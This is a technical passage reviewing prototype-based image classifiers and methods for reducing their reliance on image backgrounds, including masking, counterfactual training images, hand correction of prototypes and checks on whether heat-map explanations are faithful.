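ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes of different classes instead of deleting them. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) let all classes share one set of prototypes from the start. They were mainly concerned, though, that one ProtoPNet prototype can stand for several things that look nothing alike. In their toy example, children in clipart pictures are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network built on the assumption that pictures of one class have the same prototypes may learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog.

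PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels. It makes two altered versions of each picture, for example with different colours, and trains the network to assign matching patches to the same prototype. Let z′ and z″ be the two versions' embeddings of one patch, with one entry per prototype and entries that add up to 1. The network minimises the average of

−log(z′ · z″),

which is zero when both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. Assigning every patch to one prototype would achieve this trivially, so another term requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of pictures.

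The network then learns how much each prototype counts towards each class. These weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add to a class's score, and the training objective pushes most of the weights to zero. On the 200 bird species, the better version of PIP-Net reached an accuracy of 84.3%. It used 495 prototypes in total, and about four for the predicted species in a typical picture.

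Because classes in PIP-Net share prototypes, a prototype doesn't have to belong to any class. ProtoPNet assigns ten prototypes to every species, even if the species has fewer than ten distinctive parts. PIP-Net can learn a prototype for sky, which Nauta and colleagues expect to appear often, and give it a weight of zero for every species, so that the prototype doesn't affect the classification.

There is some evidence that this works on birds. Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and checked how often they showed the same part of the bird, such as an eye or a wing. PIP-Net averaged 61% after the label-free stage and 92% after training with labels, compared with 44% for ProtoPNet. A score of 92% would be hard to reach if many of the prototypes in use showed background. But the underlying network also mattered a lot, since PIP-Net scored only 63% when built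 on a ResNet-50.

Some of the remaining prototypes were not parts of a bird. Nauta and colleagues mention "human skin" and "tree leaves". No term in PIP-Net's training favours the object over the background, so one would expect it to learn such prototypes when they help to separate classes. A preference for few prototypes could even encourage background prototypes in a dataset like Waterbirds, where one water prototype can classify most of the images that would otherwise need several prototypes of beaks, feet and feathers.

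### Selecting the foreground patches

Another approach is to work out which patches belong to the object and use only those. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this in *ProtoPFormer* for vision transformers, where prototypes seemed especially prone to respond to backgrounds. When they attached existing prototype methods to these networks, two of the methods learned prototypes of grass for two breeds of dog.

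Xue and colleagues attribute the problem to attention, the mechanism by which each patch in a transformer takes in information from all the others. But they also trained on whole photographs instead of cropped ones, and they removed the cluster cost, the separation cost and projection from their transformer version of ProtoPNet because it was more accurate without them. Both changes may have contributed, so it isn't clear how much of the problem comes from transformers themselves.

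ProtoPFormer selects patches by their influence on the class token, an extra embedding in which a transformer gathers information from the whole picture in order to classify it. At each layer l, the method averages the attention weights A₁ to A_H of the layer's H attention units and adds the identity matrix I, which stands for the information that each patch keeps. It then multiplies the results across layers:

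R(l) = [I + (A₁ + … + A_H)/H] × R(l − 1), with R(0) = I.

The class token's row of R estimates how much each patch has influenced that token. ProtoPFormer keeps the 81 highest-ranked of 196 patches for birds and dogs, and the top 121 for cars. It blocks attention to the rest in the last layer and compares only the kept patches with the prototypes of object parts.

A further term in the training objective spreads these prototypes out. It treats each prototype's similarities as a cloud of points on the picture, and penalises clouds that are too wide and clouds of the same class whose centres are too close together. The term uses no information about the object, so a compact cloud on a tuft of grass would satisfy it, and only the selection of patches can exclude the background. A later paper, *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024), nevertheless describes the term as steering prototypes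 towards the foreground.

That selection depends on what the network already attends to, which may not be the object. If a transformer uses grass to recognise a breed of dog, the grass patches influence the class token and may be among the 81 that ProtoPFormer keeps. Because that number is fixed, a small bird that covers 20 patches leaves room for about 60 patches of background. ProtoPFormer also compares the class token itself with a second set of prototypes, which contribute to the final score. The class token has drawn on the whole picture in the earlier layers, so these prototypes can let information about the background affect the score.

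Xue and colleagues judge the result mainly by accuracy and by heat maps, which show where each prototype's similarity is highest. In their examples, the heat maps highlight heads, bellies and feet. Their classifier identified dog breeds with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the transformer version of ProtoPNet and 89.0% for the plain transformer. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so they can't show whether the classifier would perform better on unusual backgrounds.

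*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes the background before forming any prototypes. The method starts from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabeled images, which tend to produce similar embeddings for patches that show similar things. A separate module marks each patch as foreground or background, and the method sorts the foreground patches of each class into a few groups, such as heads, wings and tails. Each prototype is a running average of the patches in one group. The researchers then keep the prototypes fixed while they train an added layer of the network to separate the classes better.

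Every patch must go into exactly one group, and all groups of a class must be about the same size. These rules stop the prototypes from all representing the same part of the bird, but they also make the foreground module essential. Without it, background patches must be grouped too, and if background fills most of the picture, most groups will consist of background.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the module, accuracy on birds was 64.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full method. This 27-point difference probably overstates the module's effect, because the paper's discussion suggests that the 64.3% comes from the first stage alone. The first stage with the module reached 78.0%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 14 points.

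Removing the module also cut the prototypes' consistency from 63.7% to 28.4%. Consistency measures whether a prototype marks the same part in different pictures. Two other measures of explanation quality fell much less. Stability, which measures whether a prototype stays on the same part when the picture is slightly disturbed, fell from 83.4% to 82.3%. Distinctiveness, which measures how little the prototypes of one class overlap, fell from 96.1% to 92.7%. A set of prototypes can therefore score well on both measures while much of it shows background. Zhu and colleagues recognise this weakness in distinctiveness and add a measure of how well the prototypes cover the object.

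The ablation shows that background patches make poor prototypes for telling 200 bird species apart when the method has to use all of them. The problem in the cow example is different, because the background there is so informative that the network relies on it. Zhu and colleagues' approach should help with both problems, because it excludes patches by location, regardless of how well they predict the class. How well it works depends on whether the module finds the right patches.

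### A label for the background

In ComFe, Mannix and colleagues instead let training determine what counts as background. Like Zhu and colleagues, they start from a DINOv2 network, which they leave unchanged. A small added network summarises the patches of each picture in five vectors, one for each region it finds. ComFe compares these vectors with learned class prototypes, three for each class.

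Let Zᵢ be the embedding of patch i, Pⱼ the vector for region j and ν a class. The probability that the patch belongs to the class is

p(ν | Zᵢ) = Σⱼ p(ν | Pⱼ) p(Pⱼ | Zᵢ).

The factor p(Pⱼ | Zᵢ) measures how well the patch fits region j compared with the other regions, and p(ν | Pⱼ) measures how well region j fits the prototypes of class ν compared with all other prototypes. Both come from the softmax function, which turns a list of similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, if a patch of horn fits a "head" region with probability 0.9, and that region fits "cow" with probability 0.8, the head region contributes 0.72 to the patch's probability of being "cow".

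The training pictures have labels, but their patches don't. ComFe therefore takes the probability that a class is present in the picture as the highest probability that any patch gives it:

p(ν is present) = maxᵢ p(ν | Zᵢ).

ComFe also adds a "background" class with its own prototypes and attaches that label to every training picture, so a picture of a cow is labelled both "cow" and "background". The training objective penalises a low probability of presence for each label a picture has and a high probability for each label it lacks.

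Suppose grass appears in both cow and camel pictures. If ComFe gives grass patches a probability of 0.9 for "cow", every camel picture with grass in it adds a penalty of −log(1 − 0.9), about 2.3. Classing the grass as "background" adds no such penalty, because every picture has that label. The penalty is therefore lowest when ComFe reserves "cow" for patches that appear only in cow pictures and classes everything else as background.

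"Background" in ComFe therefore means "doesn't help to identify the class". This is often whatever lies behind the object, but ComFe, like pruning, can also exclude parts of the object that don't help to identify the class, or keep scenery that does.

In photographs of birds, Mannix and colleagues found that one of the five regions consistently covered the head, one the wings and tail, one the body, and two the surroundings. ComFe classed the head as background, along with the surroundings. It did the same with the roof and upper cabin of some types of car. They explain that ComFe had learned a background prototype that matched the heads of birds of different species, so heads did not help it tell species apart.

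Heads probably do help identify a bird's species, since ProtoPNet's strongest match for the woodpecker was its head. ComFe more likely classed them as background because other parts were enough to identify the species. The formula takes a maximum, so only one patch has to identify the species, and ComFe used just one of the three available prototypes for most species. If the wing is enough, classing the head as background doesn't make the classification worse. The small version of ComFe was 87.6% accurate on these birds, only half a point below a standard classifier on the same DINOv2 network. A bird's head can therefore be an object feature, and causal in the loose sense, even when ComFe classes it as background.

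The opposite error appeared on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. ComFe starts training with random prototype values, and with some of these it learned to classify dishes by background features. It was still accurate on both training and validation pictures. The training objective allows this because it doesn't penalize assigning a dish's label to a tablecloth that appears only with that dish.

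Mannix and colleagues report an apparent trend, without giving figures, that versions of ComFe were more accurate when they relied on the food, or on the animal in a collection of pet photographs. The difference is probably small for the pets, since the accuracy of repeated runs typically varied by only about 0.4 points around a mean of 94.8%. The embeddings of patches showing plates and tables may also contain information about the food, which can leak into them from nearby patches.

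### How much the background label helps

Mannix and colleagues also tested whether the background label makes ComFe more robust. They trained it on ImageNet with and without background prototypes, using a small DINOv2 network. They compared it with a linear head, the standard classifier that computes class scores as weighted sums of the network's final features. The tests included four variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet networks often misclassify.

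| Test set | Linear head | ComFe without background prototypes | ComFe with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.1% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new, harder photographs) | 70.9% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| Sketches | 41.2% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 37.5% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet-A (often misclassified photographs) | 18.9% | 24.0% | 26.4% |

On ImageNet-A, ComFe scored 7.5 points higher than the linear head, and 5.1 points higher even without the background prototypes. On the other tests, the background prototypes added less than a point. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other differences between the two classifiers. Mannix and colleagues cite earlier findings that transformers become more accurate and robust when a classifier uses their patch embeddings as well as the class token. ComFe also has about eight million trainable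 parameters of its own.

ComFe's advantage shrinks with larger networks. On ImageNet-A, it was 5.9 points with a medium-sized DINOv2 network and 3.0 with a large one, which suggests that a better network leaves less for ComFe to correct. None of these tests changes the background while keeping the object the same, so even the 2.4 points gained from the background prototypes may not come from relying less on backgrounds.

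### Faulty prototypes and truthful ones

Designers of these classifiers mostly object to background prototypes because they make poor explanations. Chen and colleagues wanted their network to explain its answers as an ornithologist would. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) states that background prototypes contradict the goal of learning class-specific object parts. Xue and colleagues complain that background prototypes don't point to the vital evidence, and prefer prototypes that match human vision.

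Concerns about bias and generalisation appear less often. Mannix and colleagues mention that networks can learn spurious correlations from backgrounds, and that it is hard to tell whether a standard network's prediction is based on the most relevant features. Nauta and colleagues suggest that PIP-Net might help people correct a classifier that has learned such a shortcut. They mention trust when they describe how PIP-Net can give every class a score near zero if it finds no relevant prototype.

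These reasons support different designs. If the aim is an explanation like one a person would give, any background prototype is a defect. If the aim is accuracy in new places, a background prototype is a problem only if its link to the class will break there. If the aim is justified trust, the user may need to see the background prototypes.

If a sky prototype belongs to one species of sparrow but the sky looks the same behind every other bird, the prototype is a fault of the model. It is almost no help in identifying the species and it clutters the explanation, so deleting it should reduce accuracy very little. The grass prototypes for dog breeds may not be faults. If a network does use grass to recognise a breed, the prototype correctly shows how the network works, and users can learn from it that the network may fail when that breed appears on a beach.

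*This looks like what?* (2025) lists the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its final step is simple and linear, it bases its decisions solely on the prototypes, and its prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. A grass prototype is compatible with all three if grass is common in photographs of the breed. Mannix and colleagues take a similar view of their Food-101 result, writing that ComFe "transparently classifies using background features".

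One way to tell the two kinds apart is to remove the prototype from the weighted sum and measure accuracy again on ordinary pictures. If accuracy falls, the classifier was using the prototype, and if it stays the same, the prototype was clutter or repeated what others provided. Mannix and colleagues ran a similar test by erasing parts of a few pet photographs. ComFe's output stayed much the same when they erased regions it had marked as uninformative, but its confidence in every class became low when they erased the informative ones. Such tests are necessary because the patch shown to the user may not be the part of the picture that produced the similarity.

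When a background prototype accurately shows what the classifier uses, hiding it from the user removes a warning without changing the classifier's behaviour. Deleting it from the computation changes the behaviour, but the remaining prototypes may carry some of the same information, so the designer still has to test the classifier on pictures with other backgrounds.

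## Masking the background and correcting models by hand

Deleting background prototypes can leave information about the background in the prototypes that remain. Masking addresses this by blanking out the background somewhere inside the classifier. In other methods, people mark the object in the training pictures, or inspect a trained model and reject what it shouldn't have learned. All of these methods require a person or a program to decide what counts as background, and they differ in what happens when that decision is wrong.

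### Early and late masking

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared two places to apply a mask. Let x be a picture of a bird, m a mask that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, h the network that computes features, and g the final step that turns features into class scores. Early masking computes

g(h(x ⊙ m)),

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by the mask's value at that point. The network receives a bird on a black background. Late masking computes

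g(h(x) ⊙ m′),

where m′ is the same mask shrunk to the size of the feature map, the grid of features that the network outputs. Here the network sees the whole picture, and the mask deletes the features at background positions afterwards.

Late masking can leak background information because a position in the feature map can reflect more than the pixels beneath it. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions, so after many layers a position on the wing may depend on most of the picture. In a transformer, every patch can draw on all the others from the first layer onward. The features at the wing, which the mask keeps, can therefore encode that there is water behind the bird.

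Aniraj and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species, then tested them on ordinary photographs and on the Waterbirds pictures, which show the same birds on other backgrounds. The classifiers had to name the species in both tests, so the figures below aren't comparable with the two-class worst-group accuracies that researchers usually report for Waterbirds. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and the transformer is a DINOv2 model.

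| Network | Masking | Ordinary photographs | Replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Late | 88.8% | 78.4% |
| ConvNeXt | Early | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| Transformer | None | 89.4% | 68.4% |
| Transformer | Late | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Transformer | Early | 91.4% | 88.8% |

On replaced backgrounds, early masking raised accuracy by about 11 points for ConvNeXt and 20 for the transformer, while late masking raised it by about 2 and 6. In a smaller ConvNeXt, accuracy was 77.2% with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% with the mask one stage earlier, and 88.0% with the mask on the image itself. This is consistent with the background spreading through the features layer by layer. In the largest ConvNeXt, though, moving the mask one stage earlier made almost no difference.

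How much of the network is trained also affects the leak. The table shows networks with every layer trained. When Aniraj and colleagues trained only the final layer of ConvNeXt, late masking reached 78.0% on replaced backgrounds, close to the 80.1% for early masking. Training all the layers raised the score for early masking by 7 points and for late masking by less than 1. Perhaps full training leads the network to carry useful background information into positions that the mask keeps, but the experiment didn't test this.

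A segmenter, a network that outlines objects, identified the background. Aniraj and colleagues trained it on outlines that people had drawn around birds. On a measure of overlap where 100% is perfect, it scored 96% for birds in ordinary photographs and 92% for birds on replaced backgrounds. They acknowledge that few real datasets come with such outlines. A segmenter's mistakes would also matter more in early masking. If it cuts off the beak, the classifier gets no information about the beak, whereas in late masking the neighbouring positions may still hold some.

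Discarding useful background seems to have reduced accuracy only a little for these birds. With only the final layer trained, early masking lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 88.0% to 85.7%. With all layers trained, the masked network was slightly more accurate than the unmasked one, so the earlier drop probably came from the unfamiliar look of a bird on black rather than from the loss of habitat.

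### Masks that the network learns

Two later methods learn the mask from class labels alone, so nobody has to draw outlines. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask early by using two transformers. The first processes the whole picture, since it may need the context to find the object, and divides it into several parts and a background. The second receives only the patches that belong to the parts. The method ensures this by setting the attention scores to and from every hidden patch to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero. A soft mask that gave background patches small weights would let some information through.

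On ImageNet-9, misleading backgrounds lowered this classifier's accuracy by 2.4 points by Xiao and colleagues' measure, compared with 6.0 points for a DINOv2 classifier of the same size. On the original pictures, the masked classifier was slightly less accurate than the DINOv2 classifier (97.5% versus 98.1%).

The first transformer selects which patches to keep and treats the rest as background. If it is trained only for accurate classification, it may keep a spurious region because that region predicts the label. It may also encode the class in the pattern of patches it selects, for example by keeping more patches whenever the picture contains water. Aniraj and colleagues therefore add training terms that favour coherent parts shared across classes. Some parts may still cover spurious objects if the designer specifies too many parts. A user who notices such a part can switch it off for all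 pictures without retraining. A program can do the same by dropping any part whose removal improves accuracy on validation pictures, but it will find a harmful background only if the background misleads the classifier on those pictures.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, add learned masks to convolutional networks. ConvNeXt processes a picture in four stages, from a 56 by 56 grid with fine detail to a 7 by 7 grid that summarises large regions. AIM adds a second path that runs back from the coarsest grid towards the finer ones. At each stage on this path, a small network looks at the features and decides for every position whether to keep it. If S is the stage's feature map, T a further processing step and B the resulting grid of ones and zeros, the output is

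O = T(S) ⊙ B.

AIM enlarges this output to the size of the next finer grid and adds it to the masked features there. The final classifier uses the sum.

The masks learn from classification errors. Each stage has its own classifier, which sees only the positions that the mask kept, so a mask that drops useful positions raises the error. For datasets with misleading backgrounds, Alshami and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the mask,

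(r − τ)²,

where r is the share of positions kept and τ is a target. The target starts at 100% and falls during training to 25% or 35%.

The four versions tested differ in this target and in how far back the second path runs. The baseline is the same small ConvNeXt without AIM. In Waterbirds-100, a stricter version of Waterbirds, every training bird appears on its matching background.

| Test | ConvNeXt | With AIM, range of four versions |
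|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 81.6% | 90.7% to 92.7% |
| Waterbirds-100, worst group | 39.6% | 73.6% to 78.1% |
| TravelingBirds, accuracy | 59.5% | 71.0% to 77.4% |

These are large gains for a method that uses only class labels, and it isn't obvious why they occur. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network restricted to a few regions will keep the ones that generalise best, but nothing in the training objective favours those regions. In Waterbirds-100, the network could classify every training waterbird correctly with a mask that kept a quarter of the picture, all of it water. The gains may occur because the network had already learned to recognise many kinds of bird from ImageNet, which made birds easier to use than scenery. If so, AIM might help less with objects that the original network recognises poorly.

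When Alshami and colleagues applied similar masks on the way forward through the network instead of on the second path, accuracy on the 200 bird species was 73% to 84%, compared with about 89% for AIM. The forward masks also tended to keep every position despite the penalty.

AIM masks feature maps, so it is a form of late masking and can leak in the same way. Alshami and colleagues describe the relation between mask and prediction as "what you see causes what you get". This is true of positions in the feature map, but a user who sees the mask over a photograph will think it shows which pixels were used. A feature-map position over the bird may also carry information about the water.

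A wrong mask may also be hard to detect. Alshami and colleagues write that incorrect masks would lower both accuracy and the localisation score, which is the share of a heat map's weight that falls on the object. But on the usual Waterbirds dataset, one version of AIM raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points while its localisation score fell from 68.3% to 63.0%. And where the background still predicts the label, a classifier whose mask keeps the background could be very accurate.

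### Changing the training pictures

Masking changes what the classifier receives when it is in use. Chang and colleagues leave the classifier alone and change its training pictures, using boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects. They make two kinds of new picture. A factual picture keeps the object, replaces the background and keeps the label, so that a cow on scrambled pixels is still a "cow". A counterfactual picture keeps the background, removes the object and fills the hole. Its label is "not cow", and the training objective adds

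−log(1 − P(cow)),

where P(cow) is the probability that the classifier gives to "cow". This is the penalty that ComFe applies to labels a picture lacks, and here it grows as the classifier becomes surer that an empty pasture is a cow. The factual pictures teach the classifier to recognise a cow without the grass, and the counterfactual ones teach it that grass alone isn't enough.

On Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues tested classifiers separately on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The best combination also penalized saliency (how strongly each pixel affects the output) outside the object.

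| Training | Matching background | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Factual pictures added | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Counterfactual pictures added | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both, with saliency penalty | 94.8% | 90.6% |

The best combination gained 14.5 points where the background misled the ordinary classifier and lost 3.6 where the background would have helped. If 5% of birds had mismatched backgrounds, as in the training pictures, the ordinary classifier would be right about 97% of the time and the best combination about 95%. The combination is more accurate overall only when more than about a fifth of the birds have mismatched backgrounds.

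The effects on ImageNet-9 were similar but smaller. Factual and counterfactual pictures together raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 51.5% to 58.2%, but lowered it by 0.8 points on the original pictures. Factual pictures alone improved both figures, perhaps because they also give the classifier more examples of each object.

The gains were much less clear on camera-trap photographs than on Waterbirds. Chang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training scored 70.2% at new locations, and using either kind of picture alone gave at most 71.9%. The best combination reached 74.0%, but repeated runs of the same method often differed by a point or two. The camera-trap test is more realistic, because the Waterbirds images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

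The person who draws the box decides what counts as background. Chang and colleagues used boxes for the counterfactual pictures because a hole with the exact outline of a cow would still reveal the cow. A box that is too small is worse because it can leave horns in a picture labelled "not cow" and so teach the classifier to treat horns as evidence against a cow. On Waterbirds, filling the holes with a generative model raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds by 9.5 points, but filling them with random noise lowered it by 2.9. The classifier may have learned that noise means "not this bird", which would not teach it to ignore water.

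Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, avoid boxes by generating new pictures. They use an image generator whose internal settings can change the viewpoint or background in the same way for every class. Training on these pictures helped a classifier reach 39.3% on ObjectNet, a test set that lacks several common spurious correlations. This was over 9 points above the published benchmark. Nobody has to mark the background, but the method assumes that whatever the settings change is irrelevant to the label. Mao and colleagues correctly say that a hand holding a ladle does not cause the label "ladle", but the hand could still help to identify a partly hidden ladle, and a classifier trained this way would learn to disregard it.

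### Correcting prototypes by hand

Drawing a box around every object takes a lot of work, and the boxes don't show what the classifier has learned. A user can correct a prototype network with less work, by looking through its prototypes and rejecting the bad ones. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this called ProtoPDebug. For each prototype of a trained ProtoPNet, it shows the user the training pictures that match the prototype best, usually five or ten.

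Suppose a prototype for one species matches tree branches, and the user rejects it. ProtoPDebug cuts out the region that accounts for 95% of the match, computes its embedding and adds this to a list of forbidden embeddings, either for that species or for all of them. The user can also approve a good prototype, which goes on a second list. The network then trains further with two new terms. With s the ProtoPNet similarity, the first is the forgetting loss,

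(1/v) Σ_y max s(f, p),

where v is the number of classes, p ranges over the prototypes of class y, and f over the embeddings forbidden for that class. For each class it penalises the prototype that comes closest to something forbidden. The second term, the remembering loss, rewards similarity to the approved embeddings in the same way.

Rejecting the prototype deletes it, and the penalty stays in force so that the network can't simply learn the branch again. One cut-out also covers every picture with similar branches, unlike a box, which covers only one picture.

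Bontempelli and colleagues first tested this on five bird species, adding a coloured square to the training pictures of three of them. With one rejected example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained without squares. A rival method that penalises prototypes for matching irrelevant pixels did not, even with every training picture annotated. But ProtoPDebug sometimes relied on water instead, which nobody had forbidden.

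The same thing happened with natural backgrounds. In five species chosen because backgrounds misled the network badly, the user rejected branches and sky. For one species, the network then learned a chain that also appeared in its pictures. The user accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of correction. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.56 to 0.62, although it fell slightly for one species. The gain was larger for chest X-rays, where the network had to recognise COVID-19 but had relied on marks and other traces of how the images were made. On X-rays from other collections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor for a diagnostic tool.

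The user now decides what counts as background. If a user wrongly rejects a useful feature, the network avoids it from then on, and Bontempelli and colleagues warn that someone could do this maliciously. Restricting a rejection to certain classes limits the damage. In their example, a user can forbid snow as evidence for "wolf" but still allow it for "winter".

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, give the user some warning before a prototype goes. Their method keeps the features and prototypes fixed and looks for all the final-layer weights that work nearly as well as the best ones. Let w* be the best weights, L(w*) their training loss, θ the highest loss the user will accept, and H a matrix that measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. The acceptable weights w are approximately those for which

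(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − L(w*)).

This region is an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the weights to a flat slice of the space of possible weights. If that slice misses the ellipsoid, the tool reports that removing the prototype would push the loss above the limit. Otherwise, it finds new weights within seconds. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked quite different.

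This protects the user from accidentally discarding useful evidence, but the guarantee covers only the training pictures. If nearly all the training cows stand on grass, the tool may report that the grass prototype is indispensable, even though that prototype will fail for cows on a beach.

Some prototypes are hard to judge because they stand for more than one thing. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users split such prototypes in PIP-Net. The user sorts the patches that match a prototype into two groups, such as heads and wings. The method copies the prototype along with its class weights and trains each copy to respond to one group, while most of the network stays fixed. Splitting ten prototypes in a bird classifier raised the average share of patches that showed the same body part from 84% to 90% without changing the classifier's accuracy.

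The method could make background removal more precise, though it doesn't remove backgrounds itself, and Michalski and colleagues contrast it with earlier work that does. A user who finds a prototype that matches both wings and branches has no good option in ProtoPDebug, because rejecting the prototype risks losing the wings and approving it keeps the branches. Splitting the prototype first would let the user reject only the branches, though nobody in the study tried this.

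In their study of 54 people, different users sorted the patches from each classifier's ten most mixed prototypes in the same way 89% of the time for birds and 87% for cars, but only 50% of the time for cats and dogs. Michalski and colleagues suggest that the pet prototypes mixed more than two things. If people disagree this much about what a prototype shows, two careful users could reject different prototypes and end up with different classifiers.

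## Whether an explanation on the object shows that the background was ignored

A user of ProtoPDebug decides which prototypes to keep by looking at pictures of what each one matched. If a picture shows a beak, the user approves the prototype and assumes the network identifies the bird by its beak. People read the heat maps of ordinary networks the same way. When the bright area covers the cow, they conclude the classifier uses the cow and not the pasture.

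A heat map on the object does not prove that the classifier ignored the background, even when the map comes from the model itself. Nor does a heat map on the grass prove that the classifier depends on grass.

### Patches that carry their surroundings

A heat map that highlights the horn usually means that the embedding at that position in the network's grid affected the classification. But earlier layers may have mixed information from elsewhere in the picture into that embedding, which is why late masking lets some of the background through.

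Mannix and colleagues give a small demonstration with DINOv2, the network on which they built ComFe. They took two photographs from Food-101, one of churros and one of a burger, both on white plates, and sorted their patch embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors. The surfaces under the two plates fell into the same group, but the plates themselves fell into different groups even though both were white. The embeddings of the plates therefore apparently contained information about the food.

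Here information leaked from the object into its surroundings. A classifier that recognises churros could therefore produce a heat map that highlights the plate. Mannix and colleagues think this probably explains why ComFe was sometimes accurate even when it had classed the important parts of a picture as background. Two photographs only illustrate this, though, and the plates may have differed in other ways, such as lighting.

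Information can also leak from the background into the features at the object's pixels, which matters more for a designer who wants to exclude backgrounds. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) measured this in segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of the whole picture. It averaged each network's features over the object's pixels alone, then trained a simple classifier to predict the type of background from a compressed version of that average. When the correlation between object and background was 0.95 in training, a few numbers from the object's features were enough to predict the background.

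This shows that the information is present in the object's features, but not that the network uses it. Some of it may come from positions at the object's edge, which cover a little of the background.

A prototype network with such a leak could mislead its user. Suppose a horn prototype comes from a picture of a cow in a pasture, and its embedding also encodes some of the grass. A horn in another pasture might lie at a squared distance of 0.01 from the prototype, which ProtoPNet's formula converts to a similarity of 4.6. The same horn on a beach might lie at a squared distance of 1, which gives a similarity of 0.7. ProtoPNet draws its box around the most similar part of each picture, even when the similarity is low, so the user would see a box on the horn both times. The user could tell only from the scores that most of the evidence for "cow" had disappeared with the grass.

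### Pictures drawn in the wrong place

The box can also be in the wrong place. ProtoPNet enlarges its small grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the box around the highest values. This treats each grid position as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, set out to measure the resulting error. Let p be a prototype, f(x) the grid of embeddings for picture x, and x̄ a copy of x that differs only outside the highlighted region. They define the misalignment as

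Δ = max ‖sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄))‖,

where the maximum is over all such copies. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the region affects the prototype's similarities.

Nobody can test every altered copy of a picture, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. It takes the prototype that responds most strongly to the picture and changes the pixels outside the box, within a limit, to reduce the similarity as much as possible. It then measures how far the box moves, what share of the similarity is lost, how many prototypes of other classes overtake this one, and how much accuracy falls. In one of the paper's examples, a prototype lost 75% of its similarity although no pixel inside the box had changed.

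The benchmark is a severe test because the altered pixels are designed to disrupt the model, and ordinary scenery may have much less effect. The area outside the box also includes the rest of the bird, so a beak prototype that depends partly on the neck would do badly even if it ignored the background completely.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, the network processes each picture a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and a penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. This should make the box more accurate and, as a side effect, reduce the influence of the background on prototypes that lie on the object.

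Misplaced boxes can also make a network look worse than it is. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) examined ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that uses its prototypes in a decision tree. It compared the usual visualisations with those from two methods that trace a similarity back through the network to individual pixels. SmoothGrad averages the effects of small pixel changes over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) works back layer by layer, dividing the similarity among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

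To find out which pictures were more faithful to the network, the researchers erased up to 2% of each photograph, starting with the pixels that a method ranked highest, and measured how quickly the similarity fell. Erasing the right pixels should make it fall quickly, so a smaller area under the resulting curve is better. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the area was 196 for the usual method, 181 for SmoothGrad and 153 for PRP.

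They then counted the prototypes that seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the highlighted pixels lay on the bird.

| Network | Usual method | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree with ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG19 (an older network) | 15.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background in the usual pictures, but only one did with PRP. In new photographs, the share of matched patches that seemed to lie on the background fell from 51.9% to 0.5%. The differences were much smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because it used photographs cropped to the bird, where a misplaced box is more likely to land on the bird.

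This matters for anyone who corrects a model by hand. A ProtoTree user who deleted every prototype that seemed to show branches or sky might mostly have removed prototypes that responded to the bird. ProtoPShare and several other prototype networks share ProtoPNet's code for drawing pictures, so they may have the same fault. The paper also cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise pictures hid a real dependence on an artefact, so such pictures can hide a dependence as well as wrongly suggest one.

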